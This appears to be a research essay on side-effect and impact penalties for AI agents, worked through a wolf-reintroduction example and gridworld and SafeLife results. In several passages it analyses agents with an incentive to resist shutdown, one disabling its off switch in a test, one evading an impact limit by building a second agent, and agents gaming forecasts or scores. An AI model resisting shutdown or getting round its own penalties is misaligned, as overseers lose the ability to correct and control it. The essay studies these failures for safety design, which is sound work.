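This is eleven times the usual loss of sheep and more than the loss of the whole flock, which counts as 1. The agent would therefore keep the wolves for another year even if that meant losing every sheep in the valley. It would still take any precaution that lowers its score by less than the penalty it avoids, so the problem is limited to harms that are unavoidable or that it could prevent only by giving up a lot of its score. A designer would most want the agent to stop and reconsider when it faces those harms.

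The designer can reduce this tolerance to 0.1 units by lowering the reward to 0.20 a year. But the reward is then only just above the penalty of 0.19, so an agent that forecast a fall in elk of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would expect a penalty of 0.21 a year and wouldn't release the wolves. A tight setting therefore has the same weakness as the cap on total change.

The second objection is that many tasks have no state that marks completion, and some build up reward gradually instead. Rewilding fits this description well, since its practitioners want an ecosystem that keeps changing. A rule that gives a reward of 0.3 a year whenever willow is at 0.6 or more would give the agent a reason to replant willows after every bad winter, so the ecosystem would not be regulating itself. A reward of 0.5 a year per unit of willow also comes to 0.3 when willow is at 0.6, but it gives the agent more reward for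 a valley with nothing but willows.

The third objection is that an agent with a continuing reward has a reason to avoid being switched off, whereas an agent that has already collected its only reward has no more to lose. An agent rewarded each year loses 0.11 for each year it misses, so if its owners switch it off after five years, it loses 1.65 over the remaining 15. The designer might remove some of this incentive by also counting restored years after the shutdown, since the wolves can carry on without the agent. But if the park service decided that the release had been a mistake, the agent would still have a reason to stop it from removing the wolves.

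An impact penalty can discourage an agent from resisting shutdown. In another gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a chance to disable an off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under two measures that counted only losses, but not under versions that counted every change. This is only partly reassuring, because the agent in that test was rewarded once for reaching a goal, not for every step it stayed active.

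Researchers have made more progress on shutdown than on the other two objections. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of task reward can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an ideal version of such an agent always waits for a person's decision and leaves the switch alone. With many rounds and imperfect learning, he proves that the chance of a violation stays within a limit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes another approach, proving that a designer can convert any goal of a certain basic kind into one that lets people update it.

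Either approach might remove the reason to resist shutdown while keeping the yearly reward. But Nayebi's ordering would be awkward for a restoration because it places low impact above the task. A reward for willows could not make up for a change that the low-impact objective counts as substantial. The ordering also compares each step with doing nothing, so it gives the agent no more reason to go back and close the door than other stepwise penalties do.

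### The search for a better baseline

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues called offsetting an unsolved problem and said the field needed a new baseline that permits desirable offsetting but prevents undesirable offsetting. They suggested that a causal model of the task might help separate the two, but did not build one. A search of research papers up to November 2026 found no such baseline, although it didn't cover forums, where much of the discussion of impact penalties takes place.

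Recent papers mostly reuse the older baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because that baseline avoids penalizing one action several times and never penalizes doing nothing. The description of side-effects research in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites proposals from 2017 to 2020 and gives doing nothing as the usual baseline.

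Some tests of current language-model agents don't use a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives agents 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checks whether they took any action the user had not authorized. An agent that removed the wolves without being asked would fail a test like this. So would one that hired herders to protect the sheep, unless someone had foreseen that need and authorized the hiring.

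## With what should a restoration be compared, and when is it finished?

So far, the valley has changed only when the agent changed it. Most degraded land is still changing, often for the worse, so its present state differs from the state it would reach if nobody acted. People who restore land also compare it with its past state and with an imagined site that nobody ever damaged. The designer's choice among these four baselines determines which changes the agent is penalized for.

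### Four worlds to compare with

Suppose that without action the willows would dwindle from 0.2 to nothing over 20 years, because elk eat every new shoot, while the wolves, elk and sheep stayed as they are. A release still leads to wolves at 1.0, elk at 0.5 and willow at 0.6, with sheep at 1.0 if the agent guards the flocks and 0.9 if it doesn't. The designer could compare this result with any of these:

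- The degraded present has no wolves, elk at 1.0, willow at 0.2 and sheep at 1.0.
- The projected future without action is the same, but with no willows.
- The valley in 1850 had wolves at 1.0, elk at 0.6, willow at 0.9 and no sheep.
- The valley as it would be today if nobody had degraded it has wolves at 1.0, elk at 0.5, willow at 0.6 and no sheep. It has fewer willows than in 1850 because the climate is now drier.

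The deviation after 20 years is then as follows.

| Compared with | No action | Guarded release | Unguarded release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| The future without action | 0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| The valley in 1850 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| A valley never degraded | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The first two baselines are the starting state and inaction. Under the inaction baseline, letting the willows die out incurs no penalty, and rescuing them counts as a change of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The highest λ at which the agent will carry out a guarded release falls from 1.53 to 1.38. The penalty for saving the valley therefore grows as the valley's prospects worsen. The starting-state baseline does better here because it also penalizes doing nothing, which raises the upper limit on λ to about 1.7.

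The last two baselines reverse the incentive. A release brings the valley closer to 1850 or to its undegraded state, so it lowers the penalty. But neither baseline includes sheep, so losing a tenth of the flock also lowers the penalty. The agent has no reason to guard the flocks at any λ, and at λ = 1.2 it would gain 1.2 points by getting rid of every sheep.

A designer could fix this by comparing the wildlife with the undegraded valley and the sheep with the present. A guarded release would then count as 0, an unguarded one as 0.1 and doing nothing as 2.1. This works well in the model, but only because the designer has decided what each feature ought to be, and an impact penalty was supposed to make those decisions unnecessary.

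The past and the undegraded site are also hard to pin down. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* (Bull, Gordon and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the Aral Sea, where 74% of the area turned from salt lake to scrub within a few decades. With a 1960 baseline, an agent would be penalized for every year the lake stayed dry, but with a 2000 baseline it would be penalized for refilling the lake. The restorers of Carrifran, a glen in southern Scotland, took the landscape of 6,000 years ago as their model, according to *Guidelines for rewilding* (Carver, Convery and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). In *Rewilding in the face of climate change*, Carroll and Noss (2020) expect historical states to become less relevant as templates as the climate changes.

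The IUCN guidance recommends modelling the undegraded site on similar places that have suffered little damage. This is reasonable where such places exist, but without them the baseline is an educated guess about conditions nobody has observed.

### Wolves that come back by themselves

The present is the easiest of the four worlds to measure, and comparing the restoration with it gives the agent some reason to stop the willows declining. But it also gives the agent some reason to stop a welcome change that is already under way.

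Suppose wolves are spreading from the next valley and will arrive without the agent's help. The agent has an unrelated job, such as maintaining footpaths, and could keep the wolves out at a loss of 0.5 points. The valley will end up 2.0 units from its starting state if the wolves arrive, and 0.2 units away if the agent keeps them out, since the willows will still decline. The agent therefore blocks the wolves at any λ above about 0.28. It guards sheep from wolves it introduces only when λ is above 1, so any λ high enough to make it protect the flocks also makes it stop a natural recovery.

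This is interference, and an agent might prevent more than wolves. *Measuring rewilding progress* (Torres, Fernández and colleagues, 2018) describes Millingerwaard, a former farming area on a Dutch floodplain where managers removed dykes and reintroduced beavers and sturgeon. Wild boar, otters and white-tailed eagles also recovered. An agent required to keep the floodplain as it was on the day the work ended would have had a reason to keep out the otters and eagles and to hold back the floods.

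But the same incentive would make the agent protect the declining willows. Most conservation consists of stopping declines that the conservationists didn't cause, so removing every incentive to interfere also removes the incentive to protect the willows.

The inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to block the wolves if the forecast includes their arrival. Blocking them would then count as a change of 2.2 units. If the forecast missed the wolves, their arrival would count as a deviation, and the agent would again have a reason to keep them out.

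### When doing nothing is unsafe

Under the inaction baselines, doing nothing counts as harmless, which is often false on land that people already manage. Native grassland near Melbourne keeps losing conservation value even where nobody builds on it, partly because invasive plants spread. Bull and colleagues conclude that someone has to manage the grassland as well as protect it from development.

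Suppose an agent takes over from the wardens of such a reserve. The grassland's condition is 0.8 and would fall to 0.3 in 20 years without weeding. If the baseline is a reserve with nobody in charge, the agent incurs a penalty for 0.5 units of change when it weeds as the wardens did, and no penalty when it neglects the grassland. The penalties are reversed if the baseline is a reserve with its wardens still at work.

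The definition of the inaction baseline doesn't determine whether the reserve still has wardens. If the owners had never bought the agent, they might have kept the wardens. But if they dismissed the wardens and then switched the agent off, nobody would manage the reserve. For a managed reserve, assuming that the wardens stayed is much safer, although it also makes their mistakes part of the default. The stepwise baseline can't make that assumption, because once the wardens have gone, doing nothing at any step means that nobody weeds.

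Rewilded land can have the same problem. Managers at Millingerwaard move surplus horses and cattle away every year, and if they stopped, the herds would presumably grow until food ran short. According to the IUCN guidance, this is to be expected on small sites, because they may lack species or processes that would prevent degradation.

Leaving land alone can also affect people who live some distance away. In the mountains of Mediterranean Europe, farmers abandoned many rural areas over about 70 years, and forest spread over the old fields and pastures. The trees used more water, so less reached the reservoirs, according to *Rewilding is the new Pandora's box in conservation* (Nogués-Bravo, Simberloff and colleagues, 2016). An agent with an inaction baseline would be penalized for preventing this but not for letting it happen.

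### How the comparison changes the verdict

Conservation scientists face the same choice when they judge whether a policy has worked. Bull and colleagues studied this choice in biodiversity offsets, in which developers make up for the habitat they destroy by improving or protecting habitat elsewhere. The usual aim is "no net loss" of biodiversity.

One study modelled a region over 100 years, assuming that every offset worked immediately and in full. It compared the result with the region's starting level and with two forecasts, one in which nobody built anything and one in which developers built but didn't compensate.

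| Trend before any building | Against the starting level | Against no building | Against building without offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | loss | gain | gain |
| Stable | no net loss | no net loss | gain |
| Improving | gain | loss | gain |

In a declining region, the offset sites stop deteriorating because someone now manages them, so the region does better than it would have with no building. It still falls below its starting level because the land not yet under management keeps declining. In an improving region, the scheme slows the recovery, but the region still ends above its starting level. The last column always shows a gain because even a weak offset is better than none.

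Their second model used real maps of the Melbourne grasslands and let offset sites improve gradually. Whether the scheme appeared to work depended on the baseline and the area counted. It produced a net loss across the whole landscape compared with the starting level, but became an improvement after about 30 years compared with a forecast with no building. When the comparison covered only the building plots and offset sites, leaving out the declining grassland around them, the scheme showed a net gain over the starting level from about year 20.

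Bull and colleagues call the choice of comparison "ultimately a value judgment", and their results support that. Better data on grassland could improve the forecasts but wouldn't determine which forecast to judge the scheme against.

In *Locking in loss*, Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015) examine Australian policies that assume biodiversity will decline, and ask "no net loss compared to what?" Suppose a policy assumes that an unprotected wood of 100 hectares will lose half its area. Protecting the wood then counts as a gain of 50 hectares, which a developer can use to clear 50 hectares elsewhere. Under the policy this is no net loss, although there are 50 fewer hectares of woodland than before. If nobody was going to fell the protected wood, protecting it produced no gain to offset the clearing.

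Some schemes aim for more than no net loss. South Australia's aims for benefits 10% greater than the impacts, according to Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5 setting the baseline* (2025). In the example, this would cut the clearing only from 50 hectares to about 45. Using a more realistic forecast would reduce it much more.

Forecasts are also open to manipulation. Developers can build more if everyone expects the countryside to decline anyway, and Bull, Maron and colleagues warn in *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies* (2015) that offset policies can create incentives to entrench or worsen the decline. An agent under an impact penalty would benefit from a different error, a forecast that already includes its plan, because it is penalized for the difference between the two. If the forecast wrongly predicted that wolves would arrive next year, the agent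 could release them with almost no penalty. This is a good reason not to let the agent produce the forecast, and to keep checking the forecast against similar valleys where nobody has intervened.

### Goals without an end state

Even with a perfect forecast, the designer has to decide when the agent has succeeded. People who rewild land often decline to name a final state.

In *Guiding principles for rewilding*, Carver, Convery and colleagues (2021) tried to settle what "rewilding" means by surveying 59 experts and holding workshops with more than 100. They define it as rebuilding a natural ecosystem that people have badly disturbed, by bringing back its natural processes and a complete or nearly complete food web. The ecosystem should sustain itself and have the "biota that would have been present had the disturbance not occurred". Their standard of comparison is therefore the undegraded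 site from the list of four worlds.

The ten principles that follow make that target much looser. Principle 3 bases recovery on reference ecosystems, with the caveat that "any reference point is ultimately arbitrary". Under Principle 4, processes such as succession and disturbance should "determine ecological trajectories without impediment or constraint". An ecosystem that develops without constraint may well not end up with the species it would have had.

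The 2025 guidance has the same tension. In its short definition, rewilding means leaving nature enough room and time to set its own course, but it also tells projects to set endpoints based on reference ecosystems and to measure recovery by dividing an indicator's value at the site by its value in the reference. By this measure, willows in the valley at 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the undegraded state, would be one-third recovered.

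Others drop the reference. Pettorelli, Barlow and colleagues (2018), in *Making rewilding fit for policy*, define rewilding as a reorganisation that sets a system of people and nature "on a preferred trajectory" towards providing benefits with little management. They chose this wording partly to include ecosystems with no historical precedent. But because the trajectory has to be "preferred", someone must still judge how the valley should change.

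A reward for completing a task doesn't fit any of this easily. If no state counts as completion, the agent never receives the reward, and at any λ above zero it does nothing. If the designer picks a threshold, such as willow at 0.6, the agent may reach it too early. Where willow naturally varies between 0.4 and 0.8, one wet spring could trigger the reward before the wolves had raised a litter. *Mathematical Perspectives on Rewilding* (Singer, Bearup and colleagues) notes that Rewilding Europe, an organisation that runs such projects, puts the minimum period for meaningful results at 20 years.

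### Can anyone evaluate such a goal?

Nogués-Bravo and colleagues think the vagueness is a serious fault. They found no consensus on what rewilding is, and little quantitative evidence for the results managers hope for. They would rather protect biodiversity directly than try to enhance ecosystem functions, because ecologists know too little about how the two are related. *The policy consequences of defining rewilding* (2021) says that an agreed definition would help projects set meaningful objectives and indicators of success.

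Pettorelli and colleagues are more sympathetic, but they accept that processes and flows are harder to evaluate than a particular target state. They point out that most rewilding projects do have targets, such as a mosaic of habitats, and recommend that managers write down the targets and the preferred trajectory at the start.

Torres and colleagues gave the most practical reply. Their score combines 18 indicators and doesn't require a final list of species. One part measures how much people put into and take out of the ecosystem through activities such as feeding, farming, logging and hunting. The other measures ecological integrity, which has three components: natural disturbances such as floods and fires, connections across the landscape, and the food web. Each component runs from 0 to 1, and integrity is their geometric mean. A site with 0.9 for disturbance, 0.9 for connections and 0.1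 for its food web gets about 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63.

Torres and colleagues tried the score at Millingerwaard, in the Swiss National Park and at Iberá, a large wetland in Argentina, and it rose at all three. This evidence is useful but thin, because one practitioner scored each site, both for the present and for the start of the project, which in the Swiss case was 1914. Singer and colleagues prefer to tailor the measures to each project. Seven years after the Torres paper, the IUCN guidance still reports that there is no standard way to monitor rewilding.

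So the critics were too pessimistic if they meant that nobody can evaluate such a goal, although the methods are still rough. It is harder to say whether the measurements would make a good reward for an agent, because an agent would look for the easiest way to raise them.

### Rewarding processes and ranges

One advantage of using Torres and colleagues' score as a reward is that it rises when people do less. The agent would have less reason to keep replanting willows, because that would probably lower the score by reducing the area where vegetation develops by itself.

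Other effects are less welcome. Reintroducing animals counts as a human input, so the score for human inputs at Iberá got worse while managers were bringing back anteaters, tapirs and deer. Torres and colleagues expect this to reverse once the populations can sustain themselves, but an agent that gave little weight to distant rewards might never start reintroducing animals. Grazing livestock also counts as a human influence, so the agent would again have a reason to clear the valley of sheep. Torres and colleagues warn that projects could game the score by choosing easy actions, and it is much easier to stop removing dead wood than to remove a dam.

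Another option is to reward the agent for keeping a quantity within a range. The IUCN guidance recommends recording how much each indicator normally varies in the reference ecosystem, as well as its average, which would give a designer a starting point for setting the range. If the agent earns 0.3 for every year in which willow is between 0.4 and 0.8, it no longer has a reason to fill the valley with willows, or to replant after an ordinary bad winter.

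The agent would still counteract a large natural disturbance. If a flood cut the willows to 0.3 for four years, the agent would lose 1.2 points, and it would replant if replanting lost it fewer points. The designer could base the reward on the 20-year average instead. Sixteen years at 0.6 and four at 0.3 average 0.54, which is within the range, so the agent would leave the flood damage alone. But ten years at 0.9 followed by ten at 0.1 average 0.5, which is also within the range, even though the willows have collapsed.

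Ranges cause a different problem if the designer also uses them in the penalty, which then applies only when a quantity leaves its normal range. This would make sense for a changing ecosystem, but a range wide enough to allow for natural change also hides side effects of the same size. If the flock normally varies by a tenth from year to year, losing a tenth of the sheep to wolves would bring no penalty, and the agent would have no reason to guard them.

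A third possibility follows from the definitions. Carver and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a rewilded ecosystem should, where possible, need little or no management. To test for completion, a designer could have the agent stop acting after ten years and reward it only if the willows are still within their range ten years after that.

Twenty years with wolves would add 3.8 to the penalty if the baseline is inaction, λ is 0.1 a year and, for simplicity, the valley is the original one, where the willows don't decline by themselves. The old reward of 3 would be too small, but a reward of 5 would leave the agent with 1.2 points, minus the small amount it loses by guarding. The agent couldn't collect the reward and then remove the wolves, because by then it would have stopped acting, and removing them earlier would probably forfeit the reward. It would also have less reason to resist being switched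 off after the tenth year, and it would prefer a fence to herders, since a fence keeps working without it.

This seems the best of the three for a large valley, provided someone else monitors it during the second decade and can intervene if the wolves cause trouble. It would fail on land that still needs regular management. At Millingerwaard, managers were still moving horses and cattle away each year 28 years after the project began.

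## Can the measure of change tell a gain from a loss?

The valley's deviation measure has so far added up every change, which means an increase in willow raises the penalty as much as an equal loss of sheep. The simplest fix is to count only decreases. After an unguarded release, elk fall by 0.5 and sheep by 0.1, so the measure gives 0.6 instead of 2.0. After a guarded release, it gives 0.5 instead of 1.9.

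With this change, the agent still guards the flocks when λ is above 1, but it now carries out a guarded release at any λ up to 5.8, compared with about 1.53 before. If guarding lowers its reward by 0.2, values of λ from 2 to 5.6 work, whereas none did before. Extra berries, beavers and songbirds no longer add to the penalty. Poisoning the elk now scores worse than releasing wolves at every λ, because it kills more sheep.

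However, the fall in elk accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6, and it is a means effect. A trophic cascade works by suppressing something, so a measure of losses will always penalize it. If the agent forecast a stronger cascade, with elk falling to 0.3, the highest workable λ would drop from 5.8 to about 4.1.

The new measure also misses harms that are increases. Suppose the wolves carry a parasite that would spread to 0.3 of the farm dogs, and treating the wolves first would lower the agent's reward by 0.1. Under the old measure, the agent treats them if λ is above about 0.33. Under the new one, it never does, because an increase in parasites doesn't reduce anything on the list. A count of decreases would also leave out all the waste, toxic or harmless, from the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, because waste is something added.

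The measure would count the harm if the designer recorded the share of dogs without parasites, which falls from 1.0 to 0.7. But the same method could also count the return of the wolves as a loss, because it reduces the amount of "land free of wolves". Whether the measure counts a change as a loss depends on how the designer describes it, and choosing the description means deciding which direction is bad.

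### Counting options instead of animals

Researchers have mostly tried to avoid that decision by measuring what the agent could still do afterwards. A broken vase counts as damage because nobody can put flowers in it. Three measures of this kind have received the most attention.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, looks at how easily the agent could bring about every possible state of the world. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes n steps, the reachability of y from x is γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. If there is no route, it is 0. The measure is then

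average over all states y of max(0, reachability of y from the baseline − reachability of y from the actual state).

The "max" replaces any negative difference with 0, so only lost reachability counts.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, which are goals that nobody has asked the agent to pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(action) is the best total score the agent could get on that goal if it took the action now and pursued the goal from then on. The measure is

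average over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|.

The measure uses the absolute value of each difference, so the agent is penalized for getting better at a goal as well as for getting worse at it.

The future-task reward adds to the agent's reward instead of subtracting from it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine that the agent will get a second, unknown task in the same world after the first. If that task would take n steps from the actual state and n′ steps from the baseline, the agent receives

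λ × average over possible tasks of γ^max(n, n′).

The agent receives this reward in full when the current task ends, and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step. If a task takes five steps from the baseline, shortening it to three adds no reward, because the reward depends on the larger of the two step counts, which is still five. Lengthening it to eight lowers the reward. In a world without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

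| Measure | When options shrink | When options grow |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | penalty | no effect |
| Attainable utility preservation | penalty | penalty |
| Future tasks, compared with a baseline | smaller reward | no effect |
| Future tasks, without a baseline | smaller reward | larger reward |

Whether to penalize only losses or all changes is a separate choice from what to measure. Krakovna and colleagues also tested relative reachability with all changes counted, and attainable utility with only losses counted, and found drawbacks either way. An agent penalized only for losses may disable its off switch, as it did in the test described earlier, because staying on adds to its options. Penalizing gains too discourages this, but they note that it also makes desirable change harder to bring about. Even then, according to Naiff and Goel, an agent barred from becoming more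 able can get around the rule by building a second agent, whose abilities the measure doesn't cover.

### Tasks that cannot be undone

An older approach rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. This works when the task is reversible, but many tasks are not. Once an agent making an omelette has broken an egg, it can no longer return to the starting state, so this approach wouldn't penalize it any further for setting fire to the kitchen.

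Suppose a rare orchid grows in three separate colonies in the valley, and the agent can destroy a colony but never restore one. Each colony is either present or gone, which gives eight states. With γ set to 1, a state counts as 1 if the agent can reach it at all. Destroying one colony puts four of the eight states out of reach, destroying two puts six out of reach, and destroying all three puts seven out of reach, so relative reachability rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875. A penalty on irreversibility is 1 in all three cases, so it gives an agent that has to destroy one colony no reason to spare the others.

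Relative reachability does better, but it adds 0.5 to the penalty for the first colony and only 0.125 for the last, which a botanist would probably care about most.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-task reward with a reward for reversibility in a set of gridworlds:

- In the sushi world, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Taking it off the belt counts as interference.
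- In the vase world, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal.
- In the box world, a box blocks the way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the side. Neither path lets the agent get back to the exact starting state.
- In the coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins and can save time by pushing boxes against walls, where they get stuck. The coins disappear when collected, so the task itself is irreversible.

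The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. The "exact" agents computed the future-task reward in full, and the "approximate" ones used a small neural network to estimate it.

| | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
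| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility kept the agent from breaking the vase. In the box and coin worlds it made no difference, because the agent lost that reward whatever it did and so took the fastest route. The future-task agent kept the boxes movable, since some possible later tasks involved moving them. The exact version ran out of memory in a world with three coins and three boxes, which is much smaller than a valley, and the approximate version still trapped about one box per episode there.

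A wolf release resembles the box world. Suppose the wolves can't be removed once they have spread. The starting state is then out of reach whether or not the agent guards the flocks, so the irreversibility penalty is 1 either way. The guarded release scores 2.9 − λ and the unguarded one scores 3 − λ, so no value of λ makes the agent guard the flocks.

### Returning a lost species

Relative reachability looks more promising for restoration, because bringing back a species can make more outcomes possible. That depends on whether anyone could remove the species again.

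Imagine a valley with only two features, wolves and sheep, each either present or absent. The last captive wolves will die if the agent doesn't release them. The agent could sell the sheep at any time but could never replace them. If it does nothing, it can therefore reach only the two of the four states that have no wolves. With γ again set to 1, the measures give these results after a release.

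| After the release | Losses only | Losses and gains |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves removable, sheep alive | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wolves removable, sheep all killed | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wolves permanent, sheep alive | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wolves permanent, sheep all killed | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the first row, every state can be reached, including two that would otherwise have been lost for good. A measure that counts only losses gives this release no penalty but still penalizes killing the sheep. A measure that also counts gains gives 0.5 in both of the first two rows, so it doesn't distinguish a careful release from one that wipes out the flock.

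The results in the last two rows are worse. Permanent wolves make every state without wolves unreachable, so the losses-only measure is already 0.5 while the sheep are alive, and killing them adds nothing to it. When gains count too, killing the sheep lowers the penalty, because fewer new states are reachable without them.

Real valleys have far more than four states, and discounting would soften these results. But the problem is likely to remain, because rewilders hope for a self-sustaining population, which is usually hard to remove. A more successful release therefore makes more wolf-free states unreachable.

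A designer could give those states little weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. This would probably help, but someone would then have to decide how much a wolf-free valley is worth.

### Tests in a growing world

SafeLife is a harder test than the small gridworlds because its cell patterns grow and die on their own. Its colored cells also provide one way to separate the wanted change from the rest when the task is to create or remove something. The agent earns three points for each new living cell on a blue square and one point for each red cell it removes. Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects only on the green cells, which don't affect the reward.

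The score is the least movement needed to turn the typical arrangement of green cells without the agent into the typical arrangement with it, so shifting a pattern slightly counts for little. Adding a green cell counts as much as destroying one, so the score doesn't distinguish gains from losses even among the neutral cells.

In SafeLife, clearing red cells never counts as a side effect, however many the agent clears. Wainwright and Eckersley can exempt the goal because they built the world and chose its colors. They consider it cheating to train an agent on the green cells directly, since in a real task nobody could list everything that should be protected. Agents can leave a level after completing half the task, so they can skip the parts that would damage green patterns.

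In SafeLife, the valley's willows would be blue squares and its sheep would be green cells, but elk don't fit because the game has no color for a means effect. If elk were red, the agent would earn points for every elk that died, even if no willow recovered, and if they were green, the cascade would count as damage.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in this world with a single auxiliary goal, generated almost arbitrarily. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent then learned its real task while a penalty discouraged any change in its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal.

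The table compares this agent with one that learned in the same way without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with cells that spawn new life | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

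These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. An agent trained with a simpler penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects in the removal task and in the building task with more green cells, but it earned less reward. Where cells spawned new life, this agent usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, so the figures may somewhat overstate the agents' performance.

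Removing patterns is the closest of these tasks to a trophic cascade, and attainable utility helped least with it. But one task is weak evidence, and the experiment doesn't show that removal itself caused the smaller benefit.

### The shepherd, the hunter and the botanist

Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary goal was enough because destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to reach. If an agent's prospects for different goals rise and fall together, protecting its prospects for any one goal also protects its prospects for the others. This is plausible in SafeLife, where most damage leaves the agent with less that it can use.

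A trophic cascade, by contrast, makes some goals easier and others harder. A shepherd wants sheep, a hunter wants elk and a botanist wants willows. The size of each population can serve as a rough stand-in for the attainable utility of the corresponding goal. If the measure counts gains and losses alike, the choice of auxiliary goal then determines what the agent does.

| Auxiliary goals | Penalty units, unguarded | Penalty units, guarded | What the agent does |
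|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd's | 0.10 | 0 | guards the flocks if λ is above 1 and releases wolves at any λ |
| Hunter's | 0.50 | 0.50 | never guards, and releases wolves only if λ is below 6 |
| Botanist's | 0.40 | 0.40 | never guards, and releases wolves only if λ is below 7.5 |
| All three, averaged | 0.33 | 0.30 | guards if λ is above 3 and releases wolves if λ is below about 9.7 |

The penalty does exactly what the designer wants when it measures change only in the shepherd's goal. If it uses only the botanist's goal, a high λ prevents the release because the botanist's large gain is penalized as a change. Counting only losses fixes this, but then the agent releases wolves without guarding the flocks at every λ, since botanists lose nothing when sheep die.

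A designer could use all three goals, as in the last row, or a thousand random ones. But random goals would presumably include many that nobody holds, such as keeping the total number of hooves in the valley constant, and the penalty would protect those too. Someone also has to decide how many hunters to include for each shepherd. Lindner and colleagues consider it an advantage that designers can put their values into the auxiliary goals, but they regard specifying those values as an open problem. A designer who could specify them well would have much less need for an impact penalty.

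Naiff and Goel's orbit imbalance problem is an extreme case of a measure of change without human values. An AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If change is measured by the mass moved, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

Even well-chosen goals might protect the wrong party. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and future-task methods protect the agent's own options. If the wolves killed the flock and the agent could buy another at market the next day, its ability to pursue the shepherd's goal would hardly change, although the shepherd might be ruined. The paper's alternative gives priority to limiting harm to the recipient of the agent's care. The valley has many possible recipients, and a limit that protected elk hunters could rule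 out the whole project.

### Penalties on good side effects

Some side effects are welcome. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the AI running the chemical plant discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. The AI should obviously use it, but a penalty on all change discourages this. They admit that very good side effects may be rare.

In an experiment from *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a penalty on side effects made an agent far less likely to rescue a person. The setting is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one gridworld, a vat with a person inside stands on the agent's shortest path to its goal. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal smashed the vat to get through, accidentally rescuing the person in 98.7% of episodes. With an added penalty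 on side effects, the agent avoided smashing the vat, so it rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes.

Adding a reward for improving the person's situation, which the agent judged by imagining itself in the same place, raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. When no vat held a person and there was a clear way around, agents with both the penalty and the reward still left almost every vat intact. The rescue therefore depended on adding a separate statement of what is good to the penalty.

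Counting only losses might not have helped, because smashing a vat is a loss. In the valley, counting only losses would at least stop the agent from preventing extra berries. But the agent would have no reason to produce extra berries, because they would only carry a penalty of zero. If a slightly different release site would lead to twice as many songbirds with the same willows and the same losses, the agent would have no preference between the two sites.

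### What researchers have built since

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these measures in several ways, one of which is to replace the auxiliary goals with judgments that are easier to obtain. Overman and Bayati keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but let any scoring function replace a goal, including a small language model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. The penalty adds up how far each score differs from the score for a cautious default action. It still counts differences in both directions, so a reviewer who thinks the action is much better than the default raises the penalty as much as one who thinks it is much worse. If a botanist on the panel strongly favored the willows, that judgment could again raise the penalty.

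Nayebi adapts attainable utility to agents that can't observe the whole world, by comparing what the agent expects each auxiliary goal to be worth before and after it acts. This would suit a valley where nobody knows exactly how many elk there are. The measure again counts both increases and decreases. The proofs don't depend on a particular set of auxiliary goals, so the designer still has to choose between the shepherd and the hunter.

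Newer methods also use reversibility. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ × (1 − Φ) from the reward at each step, where Φ is a learned estimate of how reversible the action is. If releasing wolves is irreversible, Φ is close to 0 and the penalty is close to λ, whether the release goes well or badly for the sheep. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this method and several others that learn to recover from their own mistakes. As the environment became less reversible, all the methods that ran without resets ended up more often in a trap they couldn't leave. The benchmark concerns agents that get stuck rather than damage to their surroundings, but it gives little reason to rely on learned recovery in a restoration.

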